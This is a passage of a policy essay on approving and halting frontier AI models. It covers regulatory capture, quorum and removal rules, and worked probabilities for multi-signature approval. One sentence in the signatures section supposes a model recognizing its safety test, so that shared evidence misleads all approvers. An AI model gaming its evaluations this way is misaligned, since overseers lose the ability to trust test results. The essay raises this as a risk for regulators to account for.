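The opposite complaint is that the biggest developers write the rules. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its testing methods together with the companies it tests. Khan notes that an authority that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best. The blueprint also leaves out the public consultation that federal agencies normally must hold before changing binding rules. It would let a developer redact parts of its transparency report to protect trade secrets. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator, who could check what was removed.

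Research on AI lobbying shows that companies have a great deal of access to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with companies or trade associations. OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending, found that 648 companies lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 a year earlier. But these figures don't show what the companies gained.

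For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen described companies shaping which problems policymakers work on, 13 described direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These are opinions from a small group, so they don't measure how often such efforts succeed. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all.

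A case from Europe fits that worry. In 2022, OpenAI privately argued to EU officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, Time magazine reported in June 2023. The text that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat such models as inherently high-risk. It is unclear how much OpenAI's argument mattered, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same thing and lawmakers may have reached that view independently. Still, OpenAI had sought lighter rules in Europe before its chief executive asked the US Senate for licensing in May 2023.

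A regulator's dependence on companies for knowledge will be harder to fix than lobbying. CAISI's annual budget is about what Anthropic takes in every two hours. People who can test a frontier model well have often worked for a developer, as Collin Burns had before the White House removed him from CAISI. A waiting period before officials can join an AI company reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but it makes the job less attractive. An authority that wants both expertise and independence will have to pay salaries closer to the industry's and fund enough computing power to run its own tests.

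### Testing and deciding

One remedy is to have one body test models and another decide whether to approve them. The AEC had a version of this in 1956, when its outside experts examined the breeder reactor and the commissioners decided. It failed because the commissioners could overrule the experts in private. The 1957 law made the experts' reports public, so the commissioners could no longer do this in private.

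An AI law could require the testing body to publish its conclusions on the day of the decision, leaving out details that would help attackers. The deciding official could still approve a model that did badly in testing, but would have to explain why. The explanation would also answer Hamilton's objection to divided power, because everyone could see what the testing body and the official had each said.

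*Slaughter* adds another reason for the split. A laboratory that only tests and reports might not be exercising executive power, so Congress might still be able to protect its director from dismissal. This is uncertain because the Court didn't define executive power. The protection would be more likely to survive a court challenge if the laboratory couldn't issue orders, set binding standards or block a release by withholding its report.

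### Terms, votes and quorums

Fixed terms now only weakly protect the officials who decide. They still help a little, since a president who fires someone mid-term has to do so openly. But officials who know they can be fired may give the president what he wants before he asks. Law professor Jud Mathews calls this "anticipatory obedience" in *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

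Congress has other tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It could require Senate approval of officials, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote. If an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require support from both parties.

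The president could respond by firing the two opposition members. That would leave the commission unable to approve anything, which would hurt every developer waiting for an answer. Something similar happened at the National Labor Relations Board, which lacked enough members to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump fired one of them. If the law required four-fifths of the members in office, the three who remained could decide alone. Basing the threshold on all five seats is safer, but the law then has to let developers keep using approved models and make urgent repairs while the commission can't vote.

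### Courts and Congress

Courts are good at enforcing clear duties. In 1971, a federal appeals court found that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a law requiring it to consider the environment, and the agency changed its procedures. Judges are more reluctant to second-guess technical judgments. When labor unions challenged the breeder reactor's permit, they won in the appeals court, but the Supreme Court restored the permit in 1961.

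An AI law should therefore set rules that judges can check, such as requiring officials to meet the deadline, publish their reasons and ask other companies for the same tests. It could also require a public log of every contact about a pending model with the White House, members of Congress and competitors. Officials could still keep a call off the log, but a judge could assess a missing entry more easily than a dispute over virus tests.

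The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. This would be of limited use because, since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can override an official only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In 2019, both houses voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to overturn the vetoes.

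A stronger check would reverse the default, so that a restriction expired after, say, six months unless Congress voted to extend it. That would protect a company from a president with a grudge, but it would also lift the restriction on a dangerous model if Congress did nothing. Automatic expiry therefore suits restrictions on closed models better than refusals to let a company publish weights, because officials can reimpose restrictions on a closed model if new evidence appears.

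Legislators don't always push for caution. The committee that forced the AEC to publish its experts' reports was also demanding faster progress on reactors.

### How many signatures

Suppose each approver passes a dangerous model 20% of the time and refuses a safe one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the law requires two approvers to sign, a dangerous model gets through 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But either approver can block a safe model, so it is refused 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the time.

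With three approvers, any two of whom can approve, a dangerous model passes if exactly two make a mistake or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

The same calculation for safe models gives a refusal rate of 2.8%. Requiring two of three approvers to agree is therefore better than relying on a single approver on both counts, though it requires three reviews.

The table also shows what happens if one approver stops judging honestly. An approver whom the industry has captured always approves, and one who is punishing a company always refuses.

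| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model fails | Dangerous model passes if one approver always approves | Safe model fails if one approver always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Two of two | 4% | 19% | 20% | 100% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 36% | 19% |

If two approvers must both sign, a captured one does limited damage because the other can still refuse, but a vindictive one can block any model. If only two of three must sign, a vindictive approver can't block a model alone. But a captured one then leaves the public worse off than a single honest approver would, because a dangerous model gets through if either of the other two approves it by mistake. Which rule is better depends on whether lawmakers worry more about the industry capturing an approver or the White House using one to punish a company.

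These figures fall apart if the approvers make the same mistakes. Suppose half of each approver's 20% comes from shared evidence, such as a test that the model recognized. In 10% of cases, the evidence then fools everyone. In the other 90%, each approver has to be wrong about 11.1% of the time to bring the total to 20%. Two of two now passes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111² ≈ 11%

of dangerous models instead of 4%. Requiring a third signature lowers this only to about 10.1%, and no number of signatures can bring it below 10%. Halving the shared error is far more effective. If the evidence fools everyone in 5% of cases and each approver's total error stays at 20%, two of two passes about 7.4%, without any increase in wrongful refusals.

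AI approvers should not all rely on the same test report, because one error in it could mislead all of them. Nuclear engineers call this a common-mode failure. In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the backups.

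### Approvers with different bosses

Political pressure can also make both approvers fail at once. After *Slaughter*, two federal agencies offer little protection against a president who pressures both. Congress can't solve this by appointing its own approver, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give executive power to an official it can remove. A state could be the second approver for models offered to its residents, and few developers would want to give up the California market. But governors can hold grudges too, and the current federal proposals mostly limit what states may do.

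Insurers answer to neither the president nor the developer. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million. General Electric warned that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government provided more cover. Congress added $500 million of government cover in 1957. This got the plants built but removed a private constraint on them. AI insurers could require tests and charge more for risky models, but they have little reason to worry about losses far beyond what they would have to pay.

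A foreign regulator is probably the most useful outsider. Several countries did their own reviews of the 737 MAX before letting it fly again, and Japan's failure to pass on American safety measures shows the danger of ignoring what another country has learned. Giving a British official a binding vote on an American release would be politically hopeless and might be unconstitutional. Congress could instead require the American authority to publish an answer to any serious finding from an approved foreign laboratory before approving the model.

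A foreign government that wants to help its own AI companies may exaggerate a flaw in an American model, so the duty should be to answer its finding rather than obey it.

### Halting with fewer signatures

When a required signature is missing, a model awaiting approval stays off the market, but a dangerous model already in use keeps running. Suppose two officials judge independently, and each would recognize a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly halt a safe one 10% of the time. If both must sign a halt, they stop 64% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones. If either can order a halt, they stop 96% of dangerous models but also 19% of safe ones.

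The law could let one official halt a model but require two to approve its release. One official could then act at night, when the second may be asleep. This is usually worth the risk of a mistaken halt if the halt is short, because the developer can restart a hosted model afterward.

The power to halt a model with a single signature would also be easy to abuse. In the earlier example, a new model brought its developer $15 million a day in profit, so a 14-day halt would cost it $210 million. Just by mentioning a possible halt in a phone call, an official might persuade a company to drop a lawsuit or change what its chatbot said about the president. A competitor could also try to provoke a halt by bringing officials an alarming report based on weak evidence.

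If a restart needed two signatures, the official who ordered the halt could keep the model offline indefinitely by refusing to sign. So a halt should expire after 14 days unless a second official, from a different body, extends it. Neither official should be able to order a new halt on the same evidence, or the first could issue one every two weeks. In the US, both officials might answer to the same president, so a judge should have to approve any extension beyond the second period.
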